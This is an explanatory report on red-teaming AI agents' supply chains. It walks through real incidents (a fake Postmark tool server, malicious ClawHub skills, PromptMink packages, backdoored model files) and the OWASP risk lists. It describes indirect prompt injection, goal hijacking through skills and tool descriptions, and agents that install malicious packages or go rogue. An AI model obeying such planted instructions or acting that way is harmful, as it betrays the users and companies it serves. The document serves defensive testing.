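# Red-teaming AI agents for supply chain weaknesses, and the published vulnerability frameworks that guide it

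## What an agent is made of, and what it means to red-team one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending email or running code. The company that deploys an agent seldom writes all of that software. It gets tools, packages of instructions, code libraries and usually the model from other people, and any of these can be faulty or malicious. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team testing an agent's supply chain tries to find out what an attacker could achieve through the parts that came from outside the company. These teams often work from vulnerability frameworks, which are published lists that name, group and sometimes rank kinds of weakness.

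### The agent loop

Agents run in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

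A model's context is the text it is given at any moment. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that arrived in a tool's output at the third step is still there at the fortieth and can affect every choice in between. It stays until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which may omit it.

Outsiders write part of the tool list too. Bolin's example lists Codex's own tool for running commands alongside a weather tool from an outside server, and both entries give a name, a sentence of description and the inputs that the tool accepts. The model chooses between tools largely based on that text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber security agencies, warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions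 more often.

### The parts, and who writes them

Those agencies divide an agent into a model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components, including the channel to other agents and the underlying infrastructure. For supply chain work, it helps to divide the agent by who wrote each part instead.

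| Part | What it is | Who typically writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces text and requests tools | An AI developer, or a third party that has retrained someone else's published model |
| Tool server | A program that offers an agent actions or data | The company whose service it connects to, or an independent developer |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions for a particular task, often with scripts | Mostly third-party developers; some users write their own |
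| Software package | A library of code that the agent, a tool server or a skill's script runs | Open-source maintainers and software companies |
| Memory | Records that the agent keeps between steps or between sessions | The agent itself, out of whatever it has read |
| Registry | A public site that distributes packages, skills, tool servers or models | A company or foundation runs the site; outside developers supply most of the contents |

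Most tool servers communicate with agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between them. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released a new version in July 2026. Automated builds inflate these counts, so they don't show how many users there are, but the standard is plainly in wide use. Figma and Supabase, for instance, run tool servers for their own products.

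The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a tool server to change its list of tools while agents are using it, so the list may change after a reviewer has approved it. The protocol also requires the agent's software to distrust a server's annotations about how its tools behave, unless the server is trusted. According to the protocol's overview, the protocol cannot enforce this requirement, so whoever builds the agent must do so. An agent's own containment may also not cover outside tools. Codex runs its command-running tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and must supply their own safeguards.

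Skills are a newer format that Anthropic developed and made an open standard in December 2025. An agent loads a skill in stages, according to the format's home page, Agent Skills. At startup the agent reads only the skill's name and short description. When a task seems to match the description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context, then follows them and runs any bundled scripts it needs. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". One important gap, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), is that nothing in the format ties the short description to the instructions, so a skill's description can give one purpose while its instructions serve another. A skill can also direct the agent to further instructions stored elsewhere, which someone who reads only the skill before installing it won't see. The same paper cites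 a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

Chu's survey uses "memory" for everything from the current conversation to permanent stores that last across sessions. The agent writes the entries, but they can include text that someone else wrote, such as a passage saved from a web page. Weeks later the agent may retrieve that passage as one of its own notes.

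### Why a description can act as an instruction

In ordinary software, a malicious library can do a great deal of damage when a program runs its code, but the text of its manual has no effect on the program. Text like this can affect an agent, because manuals, tool descriptions and the bodies of skills enter the same context as the user's request, and the model produces its next step from all of it.

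David C explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. SQL injection looks similar, in that an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat the input as data whatever it contains, but nobody has an equivalent for language models.

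The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also blames the missing separation, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C objects that this comparison leads developers to expect a complete fix, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its privileges on their behalf. On this view, a company can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should not use a language model for the job.

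Developers try to build a separation on top of the model. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give that item. This can make an attack harder, but the label is just one more input to the same prediction. Chu argues that in practice most agents treat tool output as highly trustworthy, although it comes from the party that least deserves trust.

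Skills make the separation harder still. When an attacker hides an instruction in an email, a defence can at least treat the presence of instructions to the agent as suspicious. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so the defence has to tell bad instructions from good ones. Often the wording alone is not enough to tell them apart. An instruction to share a summary with colleagues is harmless when the agent is editing internal documentation, but causes a leak when the agent is handling confidential files. For their tests, Schmotz and colleagues wrote two company policies for each ambiguous instruction, one that permits the action and one that forbids it, so following the same instruction is a security failure only under the second policy.

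Agents can also acquire new dependencies while they work. Conventional software usually settles on its libraries before deployment, so a reviewer can list and check them, though plenty of programs load plug-ins as they run. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent booking a trip to Berlin. It searches for hotels, finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a code library that the blog recommends. No list drawn up before deployment would have included the blog or the library. A careful operator can restrict an agent to approved tools, but an agent with web access and permission to install software can add to its own supply chain in the middle of a task.

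### Names for attacks and flaws

Prompt injection is an attack that inserts instructions into a model's context. NIST distinguishes two kinds by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool description, and the user is often the victim.

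Sources use "direct" and "indirect" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing test reports. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* uses "indirect" only for outside content that a skill retrieves, and "direct" for instructions that the skill's author put in the skill file. Both are indirect by NIST's criterion, because neither attack comes from the user.

A supply chain attack reaches its victim through a component that the victim obtained from someone else. It overlaps with indirect prompt injection. A code library with a hidden back door is a supply chain attack that needs no prompt injection, while a tool description with planted instructions is both. An email with planted instructions is indirect prompt injection, but whether it is also a supply chain attack is disputable. Most people would say it isn't, because nobody installed anything, but Yang and colleagues count all the data an agent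 takes in as part of its supply chain. A company that commissions a test should settle which meaning the contract uses, because the wider one makes the job much larger.

Testers can describe flaws using two long-standing public catalogues, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE is the public record of one specific flaw, and a CWE is a general type of flaw. For example, SQL injection is a CWE, and a SQL injection flaw found in version 2.3 of a booking system would be recorded as a CVE. Scanning software finds previously reported flaws by comparing the versions of installed packages with CVE records. A tester who discovers a new flaw can look up the matching CWE, such as CWE-441 for the confused deputy, to explain what kind of mistake the developer made.

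A CVE for a conventional flaw usually leads to a corrected version that resolves it. If David C is right about prompt injection, a correction can close one route into an agent but leave the underlying weakness in place. Partly for that reason, testers also use broader lists of risks, such as the one Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced for the security organisation OWASP in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

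### Four kinds of testing

When someone says an agent "passed security testing", they could mean any of four activities. Suppose a company's agent uses a tool server to read and edit staff calendars.

Scanning checks the tool server's files for known flaws and for recognisably harmful code or text, usually without involving the agent. Software can scan thousands of components quickly. NIST cautions that ordinary vulnerability scanning addresses only some AI supply chain risks, and that finding harmful behaviour an attacker has trained into a model requires new methods. The ambiguous instructions that Schmotz and colleagues studied are also hard to catch by scanning, because whether they are harmful depends on a policy that is not in the file.

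Red-teaming the agent as a target means attacking the assembled system. The testers take the position of someone who controls part of what the agent reads. They might plant instructions in a calendar entry, give the agent an ordinary task and watch what it does. They want to find out whether an attacker can turn the agent, with its particular tools and permissions, against the people it works for. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes test scenarios that each pair a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task that the attacker has hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

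Red-teaming an agent takes more than running a fixed set of these scenarios. NIST staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks in a simulated office against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted known attacks fairly well. They then tested the attacks on user tasks they had set aside. The strongest older attack had succeeded in 11% of attempts, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. Developers have long since replaced that model, so the figures are no guide to current agents, but they show how misleading a good score against old attacks can be.

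Testing a model's own hacking ability makes the model the attacker instead of the target. Evaluators give it a practice system with deliberate flaws and see whether it can break in. They want to know how much harm the model could do to other people's systems, whether on someone's orders or by itself, so the test doesn't involve the calendar server. The score doesn't show how well the model resists attacks, and a model that hacks well could still fall for a crude injection. Hacking ability does make a hijacked agent more dangerous, because the attacker can use the agent's skills. Chu includes autonomous hacking in a survey of threats to agents because designers need to know what an agent can do before they can decide how to contain it.

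In conventional penetration testing, authorised testers try to break into an organisation's computers, networks and applications. They would check, for example, whether an outsider can log in to the calendar server without permission, and how much of the company's network they could reach from there. The testers may never give the agent a planted instruction. This testing still matters for agents because they run on ordinary servers with ordinary passwords. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security work.

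Red-teaming an agent for supply chain weaknesses relies mainly on scanning its parts and attacking the assembled agent. The team first lists what the agent depends on and how attackers have abused each kind of part. It compares that list with the OWASP risk lists and other catalogues, and turns the result into a test plan. It checks the skills, tool servers and packages one by one before the agent loads them, then attacks the assembled agent and measures how often the attacks succeed. The company has to choose who will do this work. Before anyone attacks a live system, the company also needs written permission from the system's owners and a way to keep the test from harming outsiders. Afterwards, the testers rate and report what they found, and the people responsible for each part fix it.

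## Listing what an agent depends on, and how each part has been attacked

The red team starts by listing everything the agent loads. For each part, the team records who controls it, when the agent loads it, how it can change and what it can reach. Without this list, testers attack only the parts they know about and miss others, such as a tool that one developer installed. Koi, a company that sells software for monitoring such tools, says developers adopt tool servers on their own, so the servers never enter their employer's asset lists or go through its supplier checks.

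The parts of an agent that developers chose at build time will probably be the same next week, but anything the agent fetches at run time may change within hours.

### Bills of materials

Software companies already have a format for inventories, the software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, sets out what one should contain. It defines an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which each component has a list of its own subcomponents, and so on down. An entry gives the component's name, version and producer. Since the 2026 edition, it should also give a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one on the list.

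CISA and its partners want AI companies to use these elements too, but they accept that AI systems may need more and leave others to define them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed some additional elements in May 2026. For a model, its list includes the companies that trained or retrained it, the earlier model it is based on, and a hash of the model file. For the system as a whole, it includes the outside services the system calls and the flow of data between components. A skill would presumably go under "other software tools and components". The G7 elements are voluntary, and in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops.

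Testers should check the "generation context" entry in a bill of materials, which records the stage at which the list was made. A list made from source code gives the parts the developers meant to include, while one made from the finished program gives the parts it contains. The G7's examples end with the finished program, but the group also accepts more specific labels, so a red team could make another list from the running agent and label it as such.

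The red team has to list each part's permissions itself, because CISA's component fields don't cover what a part is allowed to do once it is running, which is most of what an attacker cares about. The fields are meant to identify each part so that a company can match it against records of known flaws or licences.

### An example inventory

Marlow Freight is an invented company whose 40 developers use a coding assistant. The assistant runs on each developer's machine, where it can read files, run commands and install packages. It uses one model, two tool servers and five skills. The mail tool server and the skills' scripts depend directly on 12 software packages, which in turn depend on another 190.

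| Part | Owner | Update route | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small firm that retrained a public model and posted it on Hugging Face | An engineer downloads a new file by hand | Runs on Marlow's model server; receives everything the assistant reads |
| Code tool server | The company that hosts Marlow's code | The host changes it whenever it likes | Reads and edits all of Marlow's code |
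| Mail tool server | An independent developer, through npm, a public package registry | Each machine fetches the newest version at startup | Sends email from Marlow's account |
| Code review skill and release notes skill | Marlow's developers | A colleague approves each change | No scripts; instructions can direct any tool |
| Database skill | The database's vendor | An engineer installs each new version | Script runs with the developer's permissions |
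| Report skill | A stranger's account on a skill registry | Automatic | Script runs with the developer's permissions |
| Cloud price skill | Another stranger's account | The skill stays the same, but fetches a price list from its author's website at each use | No scripts; instructions and price list can direct any tool |
| The 202 listed packages | Many separate maintainers | Versions stay fixed until an engineer changes them | The same as the program that loads them |
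| Packages the assistant chooses while working | Unknown | The assistant installs them | The developer's permissions |

The rows of the permissions column should be read together, because the assistant can use both the code tool server, which can't send email, and the mail tool server, which can't read code. An attacker who controls the price list might get the assistant to read Marlow's code with one server and email it out with the other, even though the skill itself contains no program.

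"The developer's permissions" are also broad. Janus and Simpson (2026) point out in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* that developers' machines hold source code and cloud credentials, and that an attacker who takes over one of these machines may be able to alter the software the company ships to others.

Marlow's red team can use the table to decide where to begin. The mail tool server and the report skill deserve attention first because they come from strangers and update automatically. An outsider who wanted to alter the code review skill, by contrast, would have to get the change past a colleague.

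### What a list misses while the agent is running

A bill of materials that Marlow made on Monday could be wrong by Friday. The code host can alter its tool server without changing any file on Marlow's machines. The cloud price skill keeps the same hash even when its author rewrites the price list. The bill also can't include packages that the assistant will choose later in the week.

There can be many of these late additions. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by the security company Bloom Security across dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Bloom also puts direct installations on developers' machines at two or three a day, or fewer than 100 a month, so it isn't clear what the 350 includes. Even 70 installations a month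 would make a monthly inventory badly out of date.

Another problem with these additions, according to Yang and colleagues, is that a model sometimes requests a nonexistent package by a plausible name it has made up. An attacker who predicts the name can register it first. Yang and colleagues also note that these supply chains can loop. If Marlow's assistant writes a page of documentation on Monday and relies on it on Thursday, the assistant has become one of its own suppliers. Any mistake or planted instruction that got into the page on Monday will be in what it reads on Thursday.

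If Marlow allowed only approved packages, the last row of its table would disappear. Otherwise, the team can at least log every package the assistant installs, every tool description it receives and every outside address it contacts during the test, then compare the log with the original list. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends a similar check for skills, comparing the addresses a skill contacts with those its documentation mentions. In its guidance, CISA also asks for unknown information to be marked as unknown, so the last row belongs in the inventory even when Marlow can't fill it in.

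### Tool servers: the imitation of Postmark

Companies use the Postmark service to send email. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published a tool server on npm under the name "postmark-mcp". According to Koi, 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's public code, added one line and released the result under the same name. Postmark says it had never published its tool server on npm, so the attack does not appear to have involved a break-in at the company.

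Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then examined the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. A public entry for the package, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding email.

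Koi's well-known estimate of the damage, which it presents as a guess, is 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, with 10 to 50 emails a day from each. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, gives about 1,643 downloads in total, and dates the first upload to 15 September and the altered version to 17 September. Koi writes of emails leaking "for months", but by these dates its report came only eight days after the altered version.

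If the same dates are right, all the harmless versions came out within about two days, which makes it doubtful that the developer patiently built up trust. Users probably trusted the package because of its name.

An inventory that recorded only names and versions would have listed "postmark-mcp 1.0.16" and looked normal. The producer field could have exposed the imitation if someone had compared it with the tools Postmark lists on its website. Marlow's mail tool server has another weakness, because each machine fetches the newest version at startup. A reviewer could have approved version 1.0.15 one day, and every developer would still have received the harmful version the next morning.

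### Skills: the ClawHub uploads

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users connect to their email, files and chat accounts. Its official skill registry, ClawHub, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills. Attackers began uploading malicious skills on 27 January 2026 and started uploading them in large numbers on 31 January. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and office add-ons. Most directed the user to install an extra program, which stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

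Within days, several groups found the malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. Koi (2026) had an OpenClaw agent audit every skill there, and researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that its team found the first one within a few minutes because many skills had harmful commands visible near the top of their instructions. For *ClawHavoc* (2026), Antiy CERT, part of a Chinese antivirus company, searched the registry's history. News summaries such as ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) repeated an early count, and the published totals soon differed widely.

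| Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | More than 230 | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February |
| Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills live on ClawHub at the time of its audit |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Uploads by seven accounts, 31 January to 2 February |
| Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Every package in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including removed ones |
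| Koi, updated | 824 | Continued scanning up to 16 February, as the site grew past 10,700 skills |

Three accounts explain 773 of the 798 extra packages in Antiy's count of 1,184, compared with OpenSourceMalware's 386. Two of them uploaded 450 of Antiy's packages between them and are missing from OpenSourceMalware's table. For the third, the busiest account, Antiy counted 677 skills and OpenSourceMalware counted 354, a difference of 323. Part of the gap is probably because Antiy included removed packages, and some of the rest because uploading continued.

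All the totals overstate how varied the campaign was. The busiest account repeatedly published the same few skills under slightly different names, including 28 copies of one "auto-updater". VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had examined 314 skills from this account by early February and judged them all malicious. Two accounts supplied 90% of Antiy's total.

Koi's first audit found that 341 of 2,857 ClawHub skills, or 12%, were malicious. That is a sounder proportion than the third obtained by dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the first removals, because most of the 1,184 had already gone. *ClawdPwned*, a research paper that used a different method, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, so the proportion also depends on the date of the sample and the auditor's criteria.

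The number of people the skills harmed is much less clear. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with a total of 14,285 downloads. A download did not usually infect anyone by itself, because the victim still had to install the extra program. A few skills did not need that step. Koi describes two that opened a back door during ordinary use, and a weather skill that sent out the file where OpenClaw stores its passwords and keys.

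ClawHub's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand and began hiding any skill that three users had reported. They later added automatic screening by VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Even so, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that users could download between February and May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Two of the five contained nothing that resembles ordinary malware. One, which gave financial advice, fetched a list of products from its author's website each time someone used it and had the agent recommend them through links that paid the author. As with Marlow's cloud price skill, the author could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill itself. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from launching a new token. A scanner that looks for malicious code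 would find little in either skill, because the harm lies in what the agent recommends or pays for.

The registry has kept growing, and Janus and Simpson put it at more than 70,000 skills in June 2026. They add that skills carry no cryptographic signature, so an agent cannot use a signature to confirm who published a skill or whether anyone has altered it since.

### Packages: PromptMink and a flaw in npm

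The attackers behind the PromptMink campaign may have written their malicious packages for coding agents to find, whereas attackers have long aimed such packages at human developers. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign for the security company ReversingLabs, which counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, starting in September 2025. Pezo attributes the packages to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, mainly because the targets and the attackers' servers resemble those of the group's earlier campaigns.

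The attackers published bait packages that offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but depended on other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the stealing packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers published an identical replacement the same day, then made the bait packages depend on it. The bait packages stayed online and kept whatever reputation they had earned.

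Pezo found two projects that had used the bait, and an agent took part in each. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. On 28 February someone added the same package to an autonomous trading program, in a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The attackers could then access the credentials and wallets of people who ran the program. Later versions of the malware could also copy whole software projects and give the attackers lasting access to the machine. Pezo documents this access but no specific theft.

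Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages and wrote such boastful documentation for each. This is plausible, but the attackers used language models to write much of their material, and a language model can produce long, flattering documentation for any reader. The co-author line doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. By October 2026, Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs was stating as fact, in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, that the attackers wrote the documentation to convince AI assistants, but he added no evidence.

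An inventory of direct dependencies would have listed the bait but not the malware. Panther, another security company, reports that in a related campaign the harmful code was one to three dependencies deep and automated scanners missed it. The 190 packages that Marlow didn't choose directly therefore need checking as much as the 12 it did.

A flaw in npm itself, made public in October 2026, exposed far more packages, though Adebayo describes a weakness rather than a known attack. npm's Trusted Publishing feature lets a project's code repository release new versions without a stored password. Bloom Security discovered that npm recognised the repository by its name instead of its permanent identifier, which left more than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million downloads between them, open to takeover. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. Bloom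 also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages.

Checking the publisher against an official list could have exposed the false Postmark server, but it would not have helped here, because a malicious release would have come through the real package's own publishing route. Pinning versions would have given more protection. A company that keeps using a version it has examined doesn't receive the new release until someone decides to install it.

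Malicious packages can also come from security evaluations. Vuksan mentions a package that an Anthropic model published during one, which is a problem for whoever has to contain such tests.

### Model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a public site where people download models. A model file mainly contains numbers, but some formats can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Vuksan recalls that ReversingLabs found models with malicious code of this kind on Hugging Face in early 2025. The code gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded the model. The site's own scanner had missed it, and Hugging Face removed the models after ReversingLabs reported them.

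The evidence here is thinner than for skills or packages. ReversingLabs sells file scanning, and Vuksan gives no number of downloads or victims. The case shows that attackers have tried this route and got past a scanner, but not how common such files are.

Marlow downloaded its model from a small firm. A hash would confirm that the file hasn't changed since the download, but it would also match if the file was malicious from the beginning. The G7's fields for producer and lineage are more useful here because they record which firm retrained the model and from what. The red team can then scan the file for malicious code before loading it, though the scan wouldn't detect harmful behaviour trained into the model.

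Certification does not guarantee that a purchased agent's model file has been scanned. Vuksan notes that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, treats scanning model files as a supplementary measure, and its required supplier checks go no further than the model provider. A buyer should ask the seller whether anyone has scanned the file.

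## The OWASP risk lists for language model applications and agents

Marlow's inventory shows what its assistant depends on. The red team also has to decide what could be wrong with each part, and it can start from two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of ten serious web application risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents.

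Both lists describe risks, give example attacks and recommend defences. Neither sets a pass mark, so a buyer learns little from the claim "tested against the OWASP Top 10" alone. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from the security testing company Citadelo, ends by offering tests "according to the latest OWASP TOP 10 methodology". OWASP has a method for ranking the risks, but testers choose their own methods for looking for them, so a buyer should ask which methods they plan to use.

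### Ten risks in LLM applications

OWASP (2026) dates the third edition of its LLM list to 3 August 2026, although some reports give 4 August. Citadelo notes that the document grew from 46 pages to 122.

| 2026 entry | Rank in 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
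| LLM03 Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
| LLM04 Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset, package or other outside component is faulty or malicious |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker corrupts data or the model itself to build in harmful behaviour |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use so much computing that the service fails or the bill becomes ruinous |
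| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on output that is wrong but believable |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Someone extracts instructions, tool descriptions or other text that the developer meant to hide |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search system that finds text for the model let attackers plant or infer documents |
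| LLM10 Improper output handling | 5 | Another program uses the model's output unchecked, for example by running it as code |

The number in each label is the entry's rank, so it can change with every edition. "LLM04" meant data and model poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026. A test report should therefore include the year, as OWASP does in "LLM04:2026". The editions are easy to confuse. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the 2026 edition came out.

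Supply chain fell from third place to fourth because excessive agency overtook it. The ranking only compares the risks with one another, so this drop is not evidence that supply chains have become safer. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more ways a model's output can do damage.

Citadelo illustrates excessive agency with a tool that summarises email. The tool needs to read the user's messages. If it can also send messages, it has a function it doesn't need. If it can send them as any employee, its permissions are too broad, and if it can send them without confirmation, it has too much independence. An attacker who plants an instruction in an incoming email could then exploit all three flaws.

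Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, does not welcome the entry's rise. He told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He also expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps, which he thinks cannot work because an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs. His point about approvals is fair, but it doesn't undermine the email example. A summariser doesn't need permission to send mail in order to repair itself, and removing that permission doesn't require anyone to predict what the summariser will do.

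### Ten risks in agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is dated 9 December 2025, although the year in its title is 2026 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed to it. According to OWASP's press release (2025), a review board with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute examined the list.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
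| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker gains access through the agent's accounts or permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model, prompt or other agent from a third party is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that an attacker has influenced |
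| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker corrupts information that the agent stores and uses later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve something harmful |
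| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose while appearing to work normally |

The press release calls the first entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking", so readers may meet that name too.

A single attack can involve several entries. If whoever wrote Marlow's cloud price skill used the price list to steal Marlow's code by email, the attack would arrive through the supply chain (ASI04), change the agent's goal (ASI01), misuse the mail tool (ASI02) and rely on permissions the agent already had (ASI03). Filing the attack under one entry would leave out most of what happened. Labeling each step separately is more useful because a different person at Marlow may be able to block each one.

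### A model as a component and a model as an actor

OWASP drew a boundary between its two lists in the 2026 edition of the LLM list. Invicti, which sells application security testing, explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. The agentic list applies when the model becomes an actor that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems.

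Whether a model is a component or part of an actor depends on its job. Marlow's model is part of an actor in the coding assistant, but the same model file would be a component if Marlow used it only to summarise delivery notes for a clerk.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* uses three questions to determine which of the two lists governs each AI component a company finds: whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. Invicti advises anyone building something close to an agent to use both lists. That is the better advice for supply chain work, because an agent still contains a model file, which the LLM list treats in more detail. Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, also recommends using both, because he sees the LLM list as securing the model layer and the agentic list as securing the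 execution layer.

Excessive agency does not fit neatly into one list. OWASP includes it in the list for components, but the harm comes from what the model can do, so OWASP refers readers of that entry to the agentic list.

The project's leaders also give advice that applies on both sides: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker fools the model. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, OWASP recommends checking before deployment for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

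Marlow's assistant has all three, which is why the price list attack could work. Removing the mail tool server would help but wouldn't be enough, because the assistant also runs commands and could send data out that way. The check is mainly about theft, and an assistant that cannot send anything out could still delete Marlow's code.

### LLM04:2026, the supply chain entry for models

According to HackerDNA, LLM04:2026 covers components including third-party models, datasets and adapters, services that convert models between file formats, and the software that runs models. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. An adapter from an untrusted source could therefore compromise a trustworthy model.

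One danger in the entry is code hidden in model files. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, allows this. Safer formats reduce the risk, but OWASP warns that they don't remove it. An attacker can hide a back door in the calculations that a model file specifies, and HackerDNA says this is possible in ONNX, a widely used alternative format. A tester who confirms only that Marlow's model isn't in pickle format has therefore ruled out pickle-based attacks but not this kind of back door.

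The entry also covers attacks through made-up package names, which Yang and colleagues described and OWASP calls "slopsquatting". This part of the entry is closest to the agentic list, because an assistant that can install packages may fetch a malicious one without a human ever seeing its name.

The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, describes several ways an attacker might get a bad model to a victim. In one, a popular model is no longer available for public download, and an attacker publishes a fake containing malware under the same name. In another, the attacker compromises a service that merges or converts models and inserts malware there. A company using such a service may have chosen a good model, so checking the original publisher would not reveal the problem.

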